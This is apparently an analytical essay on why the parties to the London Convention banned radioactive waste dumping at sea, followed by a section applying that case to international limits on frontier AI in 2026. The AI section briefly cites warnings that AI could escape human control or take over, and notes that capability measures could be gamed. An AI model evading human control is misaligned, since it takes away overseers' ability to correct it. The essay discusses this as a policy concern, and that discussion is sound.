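The ban is hardest to apply to navies. The North-East Atlantic treaty preserves the legal immunity of warships. France attached a declaration to the London Convention, reproduced by the legal database i-law, that it would not apply the treaty's provisions if they were interpreted in a way that obstructed activities it considered necessary for national defence. Yet the worst known violations, in the Arctic, mostly involved naval reactors, and the Convention's reporting system played no part in revealing them.

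A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody is dumping, though how weak depends on the country. A British or Belgian operation needed trains, dockers, a port and a chartered ship, so it would have been very hard to hide. A navy that loads its own waste at a closed base and sinks it in remote waters might escape notice for years, as the Soviet navy did.

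## Why did the experts' finding not decide the outcome?

The expert reviews put the dose to any one person far below the accepted limit, but most of the parties still voted for a ban. Lasse Ringius, a political scientist who attended the 1991 Consultative Meeting as an observer, thinks the usual theories of international co-operation cannot explain this. He tested those theories on the votes of 1983 and 1985 in a 1992 thesis. *Regime lessons from ocean dumping of radioactive waste* (Ringius, 1994) extended the argument to the ban, and attributed the ban "in large part" to a coalition of small states and environmental groups. There are also two simpler explanations. One is that the dumping states had very little to lose from a ban by 1993, and the other is that the London Convention gave each state one vote and let it opt out if it lost.

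### Power, interests and experts

The table sets out the theories that Ringius rejects.

| Theory | What changes international rules | What one would expect for dumping |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The strongest states | No ban while the United States and its allies oppose one |
| Self-interest | Each state's view of its own gain | Dumping states stop only if stopping benefits them |
| Expert communities | Experts who persuade governments | The parties follow the scientists and allow dumping |
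| Complex interdependence | Coalitions that use votes and meetings | Small states can win, but powerful ones abandon the treaty if they lose too much |

A majority adopted the suspension in 1983 and Western dumping stopped, even though Canada was the only leading Western power to vote for it, so power alone did not decide the outcome. Ringius explains that the other Western governments could not defy the vote because they lacked support at home. Ringius's thesis also states, wrongly, that nobody had dumped radioactive waste at sea since 1983. The Soviet Union had continued, which supports Ringius's explanation, because it suggests that a powerful state could ignore the suspension if it kept its dumping secret and had no free press or independent unions to fear.

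The power theory is better at explaining the ban. Ringius conceded in 1992 that American support might have brought in enough governments to amend the annexes. The amendment passed nine days after the United States changed sides in 1993. It did not need the American vote, but it would have had little effect if the large nuclear states had all opted out.

An epistemic community is a network of experts, usually from several countries, who agree on how a problem works, share values and want the same policy. The political scientist Peter Haas used the idea to explain how governments came to protect the Mediterranean and the ozone layer. In those cases the experts and the environmental movement were on the same side, so it is hard to tell which of them persuaded the governments. They were on opposite sides over dumping, and the experts' reviews had little effect on the outcome. Ringius concludes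 that public opinion and campaigners may also explain much of why governments acted in the other cases.

A defender of the theory could reply that the dumping experts were not an epistemic community in the full sense, because they agreed about the doses but did not ask for a policy. The Expert Panel wrote that it neither endorsed nor condemned dumping, because that choice might depend on "value judgements" as well as the evidence it had reviewed. Some members of the Expanded Panel wanted to state that there were no scientific or technical grounds to prohibit dumping that followed the rules. Others refused, and according to Ringius they settled on the weaker sentence about not treating the sea differently from other options. The parties therefore never received a recommendation that they could reject. American scientists came closer to making one in 1984, when the National Advisory Committee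 on Oceans and Atmosphere urged the US government to stop ruling out the ocean for low-level waste, but Congress kept its restrictions.

In 1988, Judith Spiller and Cynthia Hayden explained the experts' weak influence differently. They argued that governments had lost trust in scientists' ability to predict harm to health and the environment, and that more opponents of dumping had joined the Convention. Ringius accepts part of this but thinks it confuses the opponents' argument with their motive. Because the treaty required a scientific basis for amendments, opponents had to talk about scientific uncertainty whatever their real objection was. Protests had also obstructed a French plan to dump in the Mediterranean as early as 1960, when few people doubted scientists' predictions.

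A British radiation expert, M. D. Hill, made a similar point to a House of Lords inquiry in the late 1980s. Hill thought that everyone who objected to sea dumping accepted that the risks looked very low, and that "it is not really an argument on that basis at all". In Hill's view, people who lived off the sea simply did not want anything put into it. If that is right, a better estimate of the radiation dose would have changed few votes.

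### Public ideas and Greenpeace

Ringius (2001), in *Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea*, starts his explanation from what ordinary people believed. He defines public ideas as widely accepted ideas about the nature of a problem and the best way to solve it. "The oceans are dying" was one such idea. Public ideas need not be accurate, and Mirza (2001), in a favourable review of the book also titled *Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea*, describes them as "powerful but highly oversimplified".

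Ideas also need somebody to promote them. Ringius borrows a model from James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist who studied regulation. When a rule would impose costs on a few firms and spread its benefits thinly over everyone else, the firms usually win because they have more reason to organise. Wilson thought a skilled campaigner could reverse this by exposing a scandal, putting the firms on the defensive and linking the rule to widely held values. Ringius thinks Greenpeace did all three.

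*Environmental NGOs and Regime Change* (Ringius, 1997) goes further and calls the actions of a global environmental group "decisive", independently of state interests or expert communities. It describes four roles for such groups: mobilising international public opinion, building coalitions across borders, monitoring whether states keep their commitments, and arguing for precaution.

The evidence is strongest for monitoring. Greenpeace found the British dump ship in 1978 and the Russian tanker in 1993. Between those years, it gave the parties a paper correcting the IAEA's inventory to include Soviet dumping. No international body was doing this work. The evidence is also good for coalition-building, since Greenpeace brought the British unions into the dispute. On diplomacy, Parmentier reports that Greenpeace sent every party an annotated agenda before each important meeting, which must have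 helped delegations too small to read all the documents.

Greenpeace's effect on public opinion is harder to measure. Much of Ringius's evidence is demonstrations, newspaper editorials and the recollections of people who took part. A change in opinion inferred from protests cannot also explain those protests. As for precaution, Greenpeace proposed in 1992 that the parties drop the word "Dumping" from the name of the London Dumping Convention, and they agreed unanimously. But they had already decided to phase out the dumping of industrial waste, so Greenpeace may have been following the majority as much as leading it.

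Parmentier, Greenpeace's chief representative at these meetings, overstates its role in claiming that the bans would not exist without it. The IAEA lists bans on radioactive dumping in the Baltic from 1974 and the Mediterranean from 1976, both before Greenpeace began its campaign. Pacific islanders organised much of their own opposition to Japan. The Californian Committee to Bridge the Gap helped write the islands' scientific paper, and Clifton Curtis of the Oceanic Society followed the negotiations for years, although Parmentier says that no other environmental group was trying to change the Convention.

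Greenpeace also had limited access to the negotiations. When it first applied for observer status in 1981, its representatives waited outside the meeting for five days before learning that they could not attend for another two years. It therefore had little time to influence the other delegations before the February 1983 vote. France and Britain kept it from participating fully in IGPRAD until 1991. Governments, not Greenpeace, proposed the suspension and the ban, and most of the governments that voted for these measures had their own reasons.

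Greenpeace was probably decisive in stopping the British ship in 1983 and in the timing of Japan's change of policy ten years later. It was less important in creating the majority against dumping. The claim that it acted independently of state interests is hard to accept, because Ringius himself writes in his thesis that most governments wanted to protect their fishing and environmental interests.

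The thesis gives an example of how small a part radiation could play in those interests. In 1980 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a sablefish swimming near drums off San Francisco. Japanese buyers then cancelled all their orders for sablefish, wherever the fish came from. A government that acts to prevent such a loss is pursuing an ordinary economic interest, even if the fish are clean. Campaigners had helped to create that interest by frightening the customers. Ringius allows for this in the 2001 book, where he rejects the view that ideas alone can explain the change and asks how ideas and interests work together.

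### How much did the losers have to lose?

In December 1993 Duboc, a member of the French National Assembly, asked the environment minister about France's position on the permanent ban that Denmark had proposed in July. The ministry replied in March 1994 (*Question écrite n° 8656*) that France had wanted a fifteen-year review. When the meeting that voted on the ban refused this, France abstained to give itself time to study the consequences, and then accepted the ban. The ministry added that France had not dumped waste for many years and preferred storage on land.

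We would expect a government to behave this way when it dislikes a rule but loses little by it. The order in which countries gave way also fits this explanation. The Netherlands and West Germany, which were developing storage on land, changed sides in 1985. Britain and France held out longest in Western Europe. The Independent pointed out in 1992 that, of the countries negotiating the North-East Atlantic treaty, only these two owned nuclear submarines. Russia, whose tankers were full, had the most to lose and was the only party to opt out.

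The explanation works less well for Britain in 1993, because a government with nothing at stake would not have bothered with the "desperate diplomacy" that The Independent described the day after the vote. In 1983 several countries had large plans for disposal at sea, so the explanation fits that year badly. The US Navy was considering sea disposal for old submarines, and according to Parmentier, the American energy department hoped to dump thousands of cubic metres of contaminated soil left from the wartime atomic bomb programme. France, West Germany and Italy also hoped to resume dumping.

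Low stakes explain why the ban's opponents accepted it in 1993, but not why anyone wanted a ban. Nor do they explain why the stakes had fallen, which was partly because ten years without dumping had forced governments to make other plans. The best evidence that the stakes mattered is that the parties did not stop the discharges from Sellafield and La Hague, which would have meant closing working plants.

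### One state, one vote, and a way out

The choice of forum made a large difference. In 1985 two groups of countries considered much the same science. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members were industrial countries, published a review that found the Atlantic site suitable for five more years of dumping. A few months later the parties to the London Convention extended the suspension. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists wrote the review and governments voted on the extension. But Kiribati and Nauru were not members of the OECD, and in London they had two votes to Britain's one.

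Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the American scholars who developed the theory of complex interdependence, would have expected something close to this. They argued that where military force is useless, small states can use an organisation's rules to beat large ones. Ringius thinks their theory comes nearest to explaining the case, but objects that they ignored domestic politics, particularly the possibility that a campaign group would join forces with a country's own unions to make its government comply.

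They also thought that powerful states might destroy an organisation that turned against them. In 1985 Britain warned that the majority's tactics had brought the meeting close to the point where some parties "might have to reconsider the terms of their participation". The United States complained that the Convention was becoming politicised. The threat to leave was plausible because these states could have gone on co-operating on nuclear waste through the OECD and the IAEA. But nobody left. The resolution did not bind them, and they could opt out of any binding amendment the majority adopted, so leaving would have brought them public criticism and no extra legal freedom.

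Ringius found that the United States had proposed the opt-out procedure in 1972, and quotes one of its negotiators, who explained that a state would have to make a positive act of refusal, "theoretically made more difficult by publicity and peer pressure". The designers wanted to let states opt out but make it embarrassing to do so. Twenty years later the rule worked much as they had intended, but in support of a ban that the US government had spent a decade opposing.

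Fishing interests and public pressure explain much better than the voting rules why governments wanted a ban. The rules cannot explain why a majority formed, since they were the same in 1975, when dumping continued, and in 1983 they prevented the islands' amendment from passing. They did allow the governments that wanted a ban to adopt one, and by 1993 the others had little to lose, which made it easier for them to give in. The experts' estimate of the dose plays almost no part in this explanation.

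### The case that politics overrode the science

Many marine scientists thought that the parties had ignored them. GESAMP, a joint group of experts that advised the United Nations agencies on marine pollution, saw the suspension as a sign of "lack of confidence in the regulatory process". At the 1985 meeting, a representative of the Expert Panel complained that some parties had ignored or distorted the panel's findings to exaggerate the uncertainties. France complained that emotion, politics and science were being mixed.

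The critics' case rests on the treaty's rules for amendment. Governments that wanted to ban dumping for other than scientific or technical reasons could have amended the main articles, because Article XV doesn't require such reasons for those amendments. But that would have bound only the parties that accepted the change. The majority instead amended the annexes, which had a stronger effect but was supposed to require a scientific justification.

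The majority also looks bad for responding to a favourable review by asking for a broader one. Some leading opponents were in a weak position to criticise others. Spain, for example, led the campaign for years although it had no permanent disposal site for its own waste. And if governments may ban something safe because the public fears it, campaigners can obtain almost any ban they like by frightening the public, including bans that increase the danger by pushing people towards a worse alternative.

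### The case that the science answered a different question

On the other view, nobody overrode the science, because the scientists and the parties faced different questions. The scientists had been asked how large the dose would be, while the parties had to decide who may impose a risk on whom. The Expert Panel's remark about value judgements supports this view. Ringius compares the dispute to what the American physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-science, meaning questions that scientists can be asked but cannot answer.

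Supporters of the ban also had a technical basis of sorts. In its final statement, as Parmentier quotes it, IGPRAD observed that radioactive substances diffuse in seawater and may cross borders, and that drums at sea are relatively difficult to monitor and retrieve. It considered these points "a necessary part of any assessment" of sea disposal. Because they are facts about the physical world, a government could cite them under Article XV. They matter for what they imply about consent, fairness and the chance to correct mistakes, though they do not prove that dumping is dangerous.

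Consent was the islanders' main argument. The British and Japanese governments could issue dumping permits without asking the people who fished in the same ocean. Villagers beside a proposed repository at least have votes, courts and a local newspaper, but Pacific islanders had no say in Japanese politics. One objection is that no country can ask the whole world's permission for every trace of pollution from its ships, chimneys and hospital drains. There must be some level of risk below which a country may go ahead without asking, and one would need the dose estimate to decide whether dumping fell below it. The islanders could answer that this risk was avoidable, since Japan could keep its drums of waste at home.

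If the panel's figure of 1,000 cases of death or severe harm from past Atlantic dumping is right, and the cases fall evenly on the world's population, Britain would suffer about a dozen of them, because it had a little over 1 per cent of that population in the 1980s. Other countries would suffer the rest, although Britain had dumped most of the radioactivity and received the electricity and weapons produced along with it. This shows only the rough proportion, because populations will change a great deal over 10,000 years. Atle Fretheim, an official of Norway's environment ministry, made the same argument in 1990, when he wrote that ocean disposal does not share costs and benefits equally between states.

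Compensation could work for a fisherman who lost sales, but nobody can pay people who will live 4,000 years from now and will never know that the waste harmed them. Disposal on land has the same problem if a repository leaks, though more of the victims would probably live in the country that buried the waste.

Fretheim also wrote of the problem of "no return". A *Times* editorial in February 1983 had put it more plainly, calling it a bad idea in principle to put dangerous things "where you cannot keep an eye on them". The value of being able to retrieve waste depends on how likely people are to regret disposing of it. The marine scientists Mike Bewers and Chris Garrett argued in 1987 that the panel was unlikely to have underestimated the collective dose by more than a factor of ten or so. If they were right, governments were unlikely to discover anything alarming enough to make them want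 the drums back. Critics of storage also had a fair point that it only postpones the decision. Alan Preston, writing in 1983, thought storage was expensive and might protect people no better than prompt disposal. Engineers do not intend to reopen a sealed repository either, although doing so would be easier than recovering drums from four kilometres down.

The arguments from consent, distribution and irreversibility are good, and a low dose weakens them but does not remove them. But the parties did not apply them consistently. Ireland had not consented to the discharges from Sellafield, received none of the electricity and could not have taken the caesium back out of the sea. Anyone who banned dumping on these principles should have been at least as concerned about those discharges. The meeting had an excuse, because the Convention did not cover discharges from pipes, but the governments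 did not, since they could have negotiated a stricter treaty on them and mostly chose not to.

The first view is therefore right that the ban stretched Article XV and that many governments would have voted for it whatever the scientists had found. But it is wrong if it means that a small dose was enough to make dumping permissible, which the reviewers never claimed.

### Was the ban wise?

Some scientists thought that protecting the sea would endanger people on land. Charles Osterberg, a former director of the IAEA's marine laboratory in Monaco, asked in 1981 whether it made sense to keep the ocean untouched, when it holds 97 per cent of the world's water, while risking the small supply of fresh water that people drink. Michael Champ, an American scientist, argued in 1990 that laws to protect the sea were forcing the most toxic wastes onto land, where people grow nearly all their food. This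 is a serious argument about sewage sludge and industrial chemicals, which cities and factories produce in enormous volumes, but it applies less well to radioactive waste. There were few drums of it, and a country could keep them in a building or put them in deep, dry rock, far from any drinking water.

The case for an exception was stronger for large objects. According to The Independent, British officials argued that cutting up and burying bulky items such as old submarines could expose people to more radiation than sinking them would. If so, the ban may increase the total harm, and the extra dose goes to identifiable dockyard workers instead of being spread over the whole world. That might still be fairer, because the workers belong to the country that benefited, and their employer can pay them and measure and limit their exposure.

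Ministers never published convincing evidence that sea disposal was better for submarines and steam generators. In November 1993, according to Hansard, one minister said only that it "may represent" the best practicable environmental option for them, and that the government was pursuing a solution on land. Three months later, in Hansard's *Nuclear waste dumping at sea*, the agriculture minister said more confidently that studies "have shown" sea dumping to be the best option for certain types of waste, but she didn't name the types or the studies. The claim that the ban ruled out a better option for submarines and steam generators is plausible, but Britain had not demonstrated it.

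A later dispute is a reason for some caution about such claims. In 1995 Shell planned, with British approval, to sink the *Brent Spar*, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. It abandoned the plan after a Greenpeace campaign and consumer boycotts, and by 1998 it had decided to turn the buoy into part of a quay in Norway. Parmentier says that dumping came last among Shell's seven short-listed options on every measure except perhaps cost, and that engineering firms began to advertise their dismantling services once North-East Atlantic governments had banned the dumping of such structures. Parmentier is not neutral, and a contaminated steam generator could not be reused in a quay as the buoy was. Still, companies have little reason to look for alternatives while dumping at sea is allowed and cheap.

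Robert Clark, who had served on Britain's Holliday review, worried about a different consequence. He wrote in 1989 that if governments had already decided to keep waste out of the sea, marine science "no longer has an effective contribution to make" to decisions about where waste should go. Charles Hollister of Woods Hole, discussing sewage sludge, similarly asked whether it made sense to close off 70 per cent of the earth's surface without even studying it. They had reason to worry, since the first 25-year study of the ban seems to have involved no new research at sea.

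For ordinary drums, the ban was probably wise, or at least a small sacrifice. Governments gave up a disposal route they no longer used, and the ban ended a practice that neighbouring countries feared and nobody could reverse. The ban is harder to defend for the few large objects that might expose more people to radiation if disposed of on land. The parties could have voted on an exception for each such object after an independent comparison of land and sea disposal, which would have met most of the objection about consent. Britain and France instead asked for the right to leave the ban after fifteen years and decide for themselves, an arrangement other countries had objected to since 1983.

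## What does the case suggest for states without frontier AI that want limits on it?

In late 2026 the United States and China dominate artificial intelligence (AI) much as Britain dominated Atlantic dumping in 1983. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. AI will affect other countries too, and some of their governments want limits. In the dumping case, states with nothing to give up called for a halt, the known dumpers stopped, and a binding ban followed ten years later. Dumping was worth little to the states that gave it up, which makes the case a weaker precedent for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, because the United States and China have a great deal to lose by limiting it.

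### Who builds frontier AI, and what other governments want

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth. These figures are from a United Nations scientific panel, cited in a briefing for the Brookings Institution by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Radioactive dumping in the North-East Atlantic was also concentrated, with about 83 per cent of the radioactivity coming from Britain.

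Britain, which led the resistance to the 1983 suspension, is now asking for international rules. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. In a statement published that day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. It would have four parts:

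- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

As described so far, the compact would stop someone from training a stronger model only if governments agreed that a model nobody could control had failed the first test. It is closer to the permit system of 1972 than to the suspension of 1983. Still, Britain's view of the burden of proof has changed. In 1983 it said that anyone who wanted to change the rules had to show that dumping was unsafe. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, now warns that safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems,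 according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham had already presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The description is partly fair. Britain is not a complete outsider, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns DeepMind.

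The United Nations has moved more slowly and included more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States and Paraguay as voting against.

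The panel's first report, in July, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. It added that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yet the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Expert Panel on dumping had made much the same choice in 1985, and both sides then quoted the parts of its report that suited them. At the launch of the AI report, however, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

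All 193 UN members could attend the first session of the Global Dialogue that month. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Campaigners have asked for firmer limits. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. That deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not reached an agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The first condition resembles the 1985 demand for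 proof that dumping was harmless, but it is easier to meet because scientists can agree that something is safe without agreeing that it carries no risk.

Limits on frontier AI have some support inside the leading country. In November, *Reason* magazine reported on a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September 2026. The bill has not become law. Congress imposed the 1982 moratorium on American dumping against the president's wishes, but the country had not dumped radioactive waste at sea for twelve years.

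### The American and Chinese positions

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this.

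Neither government has offered other states a vote on what the guardrails should be. If the two countries reach a deal, it may resemble the OECD's supervision of Atlantic dumping, which the Western countries involved ran among themselves, without representation for Pacific islanders.

The American government relies on voluntary measures at home. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Abroad, the United States has built Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals that had 24 signatories by the summer. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Both groups offer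 members access to technology or supplies, so a government that wants limits on AI has something to lose if it offends the United States or China.

### The companies' own proposals

Two of the leading developers have called for limits themselves. On the day of Burnham's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

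Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a joint scheme the same day. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some restraint, which nobody on the dumping side did in 1983. In 1982, the UK Atomic Energy Authority had even gone to court to keep protesters off its ship. Such offers should make a limit easier to reach, but these are small or conditional. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and OpenAI's plan depends on rivals agreeing to it.

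States without frontier AI have reason to read proposed limits carefully, because a limit that the leading AI companies design for themselves could protect their lead. The Nordic countries' 1983 proposal would have let existing dumpers continue until 1990 while barring newcomers. That was tolerable because almost no other country wanted to dump, whereas many countries want to build AI.

### Comparing the conditions

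The table compares the conditions that helped the opponents of dumping with those facing states that want to limit AI.

| Condition | Radioactive dumping, 1983–1993 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to practising states | Low; it saved Britain a few million pounds a year | High, for both the economy and the armed forces |
| Cost of stopping alone | Storage of the drums | Storage has no equivalent; a rival may pull ahead |
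| Substitutes | Stores and repositories on land | Existing or more specialised AI, which does less |
| Forum for a majority | A treaty that already included most dumping states | The General Assembly, which cannot bind anyone |
| Harm to outsiders | Very small doses, and lost fish sales | Cyberattacks and perhaps loss of control, alongside large benefits |
| Detectability | Campaigners could film ships, but a navy hid its dumping | Large data centres are visible, but what they train is not |
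| Outsiders' leverage | Fishing grounds, ports and transport unions | Chip-making equipment, markets and some data-centre sites |
| Expert opinion | Mostly reassuring about the dose | Divided, with many leading researchers alarmed |

The first two conditions did the most to make dumping easy to give up, and AI differs most from dumping on those two.

### The price of stopping

A protest that made dumping at sea slightly more trouble than storage was enough to end it. Putting the whole British cargo planned for 1983 elsewhere would have cost about £4.5 million. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and expect to earn it back with models stronger than today's. The US and Chinese governments also see AI as a source of military power, so a protest of the same size would have little effect on AI development.

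The states that dumped waste were not competing with one another. If Britain had stopped and Switzerland had carried on, Britain would have paid for some storage and lost nothing to the Swiss. An AI developer that stops may lose customers to its competitors, and a government that makes its developers stop may fear that a hostile state will gain a decisive advantage. Each could prefer that everyone stop and still refuse to go first. A treaty can solve this kind of problem if each side can check that the other is complying. The suspension of dumping didn't depend on such checks, which is one reason it lasted ten years without inspectors.

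The comparison is harder to judge on substitutes. Drums kept out of the Atlantic could be stored in a shed while the reactors that produced them kept running. A cap on stronger models would likewise leave existing ones in use, so countries would keep their current benefits and give up only further gains. Supporters of a pause can also argue from irreversibility. A developer can postpone training a model, but nobody can recall one once people have downloaded copies, just as Britain could not collect its drums from four kilometres down. But a shed did everything that the seabed did, at modest cost. If stronger AI would find new medicines that weaker models could not, a pause would harm the people who had to wait for them.

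### Harm, and the wish for a share

If the warnings about losing control of AI are right, states without frontier AI have a stronger complaint than the states that objected to dumping had. The most exposed person stood to receive less than a thousandth of the annual dose limit from the Atlantic drums. A loss of control over AI could affect everybody, including people in countries that never hosted a developer. The argument from consent applies to both cases, because Nauru had no vote in the country creating the risk in 1983 and has none today.

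Some of the harm may also be immediate. Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. An incident like this may influence a government more than a forecast would, much as unsold fish did in Spain.

Limiting AI is harder because AI also brings benefits. Most governments want more of it, and sooner, whereas no fishing town wanted radioactive waste. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group that ranked building up countries' own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

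A vote in November 2026 showed how far this divides the countries without frontier AI. Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and its use in development, and a committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating the technology and setting its rules. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, called AI "a technology for everyone", according to the Russian state outlet Vesti, which also reported that the resolution urges wider access for developing countries.

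The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan all objected. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly about procedure. Excluding abstentions, the supporters had 58 per cent of the vote, compared with 76 per cent for the dumping suspension in 1983, and they were not asking anyone to limit anything. Countries without frontier AI have not yet formed a coalition to restrain it. Some mainly want to catch up, and many of the richer ones are American allies.

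### A forum where the leaders would lose

Kiribati and Nauru could bring their case under a treaty that Britain and the United States had already joined. The dumping states had accepted majority voting when the treaty still allowed most of their dumping and let them opt out of changes, but they were later in the minority.

AI has no treaty like the London Convention. The General Assembly gives every state one vote, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either can block or weaken the Manchester Compact. Most small states also have no seat of their own there. A treaty that middle-sized countries write among themselves would avoid the veto, but it would bind only those that joined. The South Pacific treaty of 1985 banned dumping in its region, but it did not bind Japan, which stayed out.

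The London Convention suggests starting with a mild treaty that the leading states are willing to sign. Its main articles might only require developers to report incidents and admit inspectors. An annex could list the kinds of system that need a permit and the kinds that are banned, and a two-thirds vote could move a system from one list to the other. An opt-out would make the treaty easier for the United States and China to accept, but it would also weaken any ban. Still, Russia, the only country to opt out of the dumping ban in 1994, apparently stopped dumping and accepted the ban eleven years later.

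The obvious objection is that governments have learned from the dumping case. American negotiators who remember how a permissive treaty turned into a ban would probably insist on consensus this time. The United States voted against even a scientific panel with no power over anyone.

### Catching a breach, and making it costly

Dumping was easy to define. Whether a drum was on a ship bound for the Atlantic site was a simple question of fact, and a laboratory could measure the radioactivity in each kilogram of waste. Governments still argued for years about the level below which material should not count as radioactive.

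AI capability has no accepted unit. OpenAI's proposal relies on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days after the proposal, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's perplexity figures, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. A limit on computing power would be simpler to check, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and use a great deal of electricity. But it would limit capability only roughly, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same chips.

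Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture looks the same whether the machines are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The Soviet navy hid its dumping for three decades even though it had to send ships to sea to do it. Greenpeace exposed the Russian dumping of 1993 by recording it from a boat. Outside campaigners have no comparable way to watch a training run, so they would depend on employees who speak out or on access that the company or its government allows.

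States without frontier AI have some leverage over it. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. In principle this is more power than British seamen had over Switzerland's waste, because neither American nor Chinese developers could expand for long without new chips. But it would be hard to use. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement, and both depend on the United States for their security. Cutting off supply also wouldn't stop the chips already installed from working.

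Control over markets and data centre sites gives these states less leverage than Pacific governments got from being able to threaten Japan's fishing in their waters. The European Union can stop a company from selling a model to its 450 million people, but the company can still train models in Texas. A country can close the data centres it hosts, but countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest systems. Most of what AI developers need is already in their home countries or controlled by allies.

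States without frontier AI could also look for support inside the leading countries. In 1983, British workers, not foreign governments, stopped the British ship. Engineers at AI companies are in a comparable position because their employers cannot easily replace them, and so are American towns that decide whether to allow a new data centre. But the British operation used one ship and a few trains, so four unions could stop it. AI developers have many sites, and a strike threatens them less each year because their models increasingly do the engineers' work.

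### Experts who disagree

Experts mostly reassured governments about the radiation dose from dumping, whereas several of the most prominent AI researchers are alarmed about AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. But Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton, has long dismissed such fears. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

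States that want limits on frontier AI can cite warnings from some of the field's founders. Kiribati and Nauru had no comparable support when they opposed dumping. Britain could tell them that they had made no scientific case, and the reviews largely supported Britain's position. A government that gave the same reply about AI would have to explain why it was ignoring the founders' warnings.

The parties banned dumping even though experts had found little risk. Governments responded to fishermen, voters and unions. Expert opinion may therefore count for less than either side of the AI debate hopes. Expert warnings alone may not stop AI, especially while other experts disagree and each government can choose the experts it prefers.

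### The votes on autonomous weapons

The closest recent test is the effort to regulate weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Many of the states that make these weapons also lead in AI or military technology, and a large majority of other states want rules. The General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. That year 152 states supported the resolution, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The table gives the votes for the next two years, when a committee voted first and the full Assembly a few weeks later.

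| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

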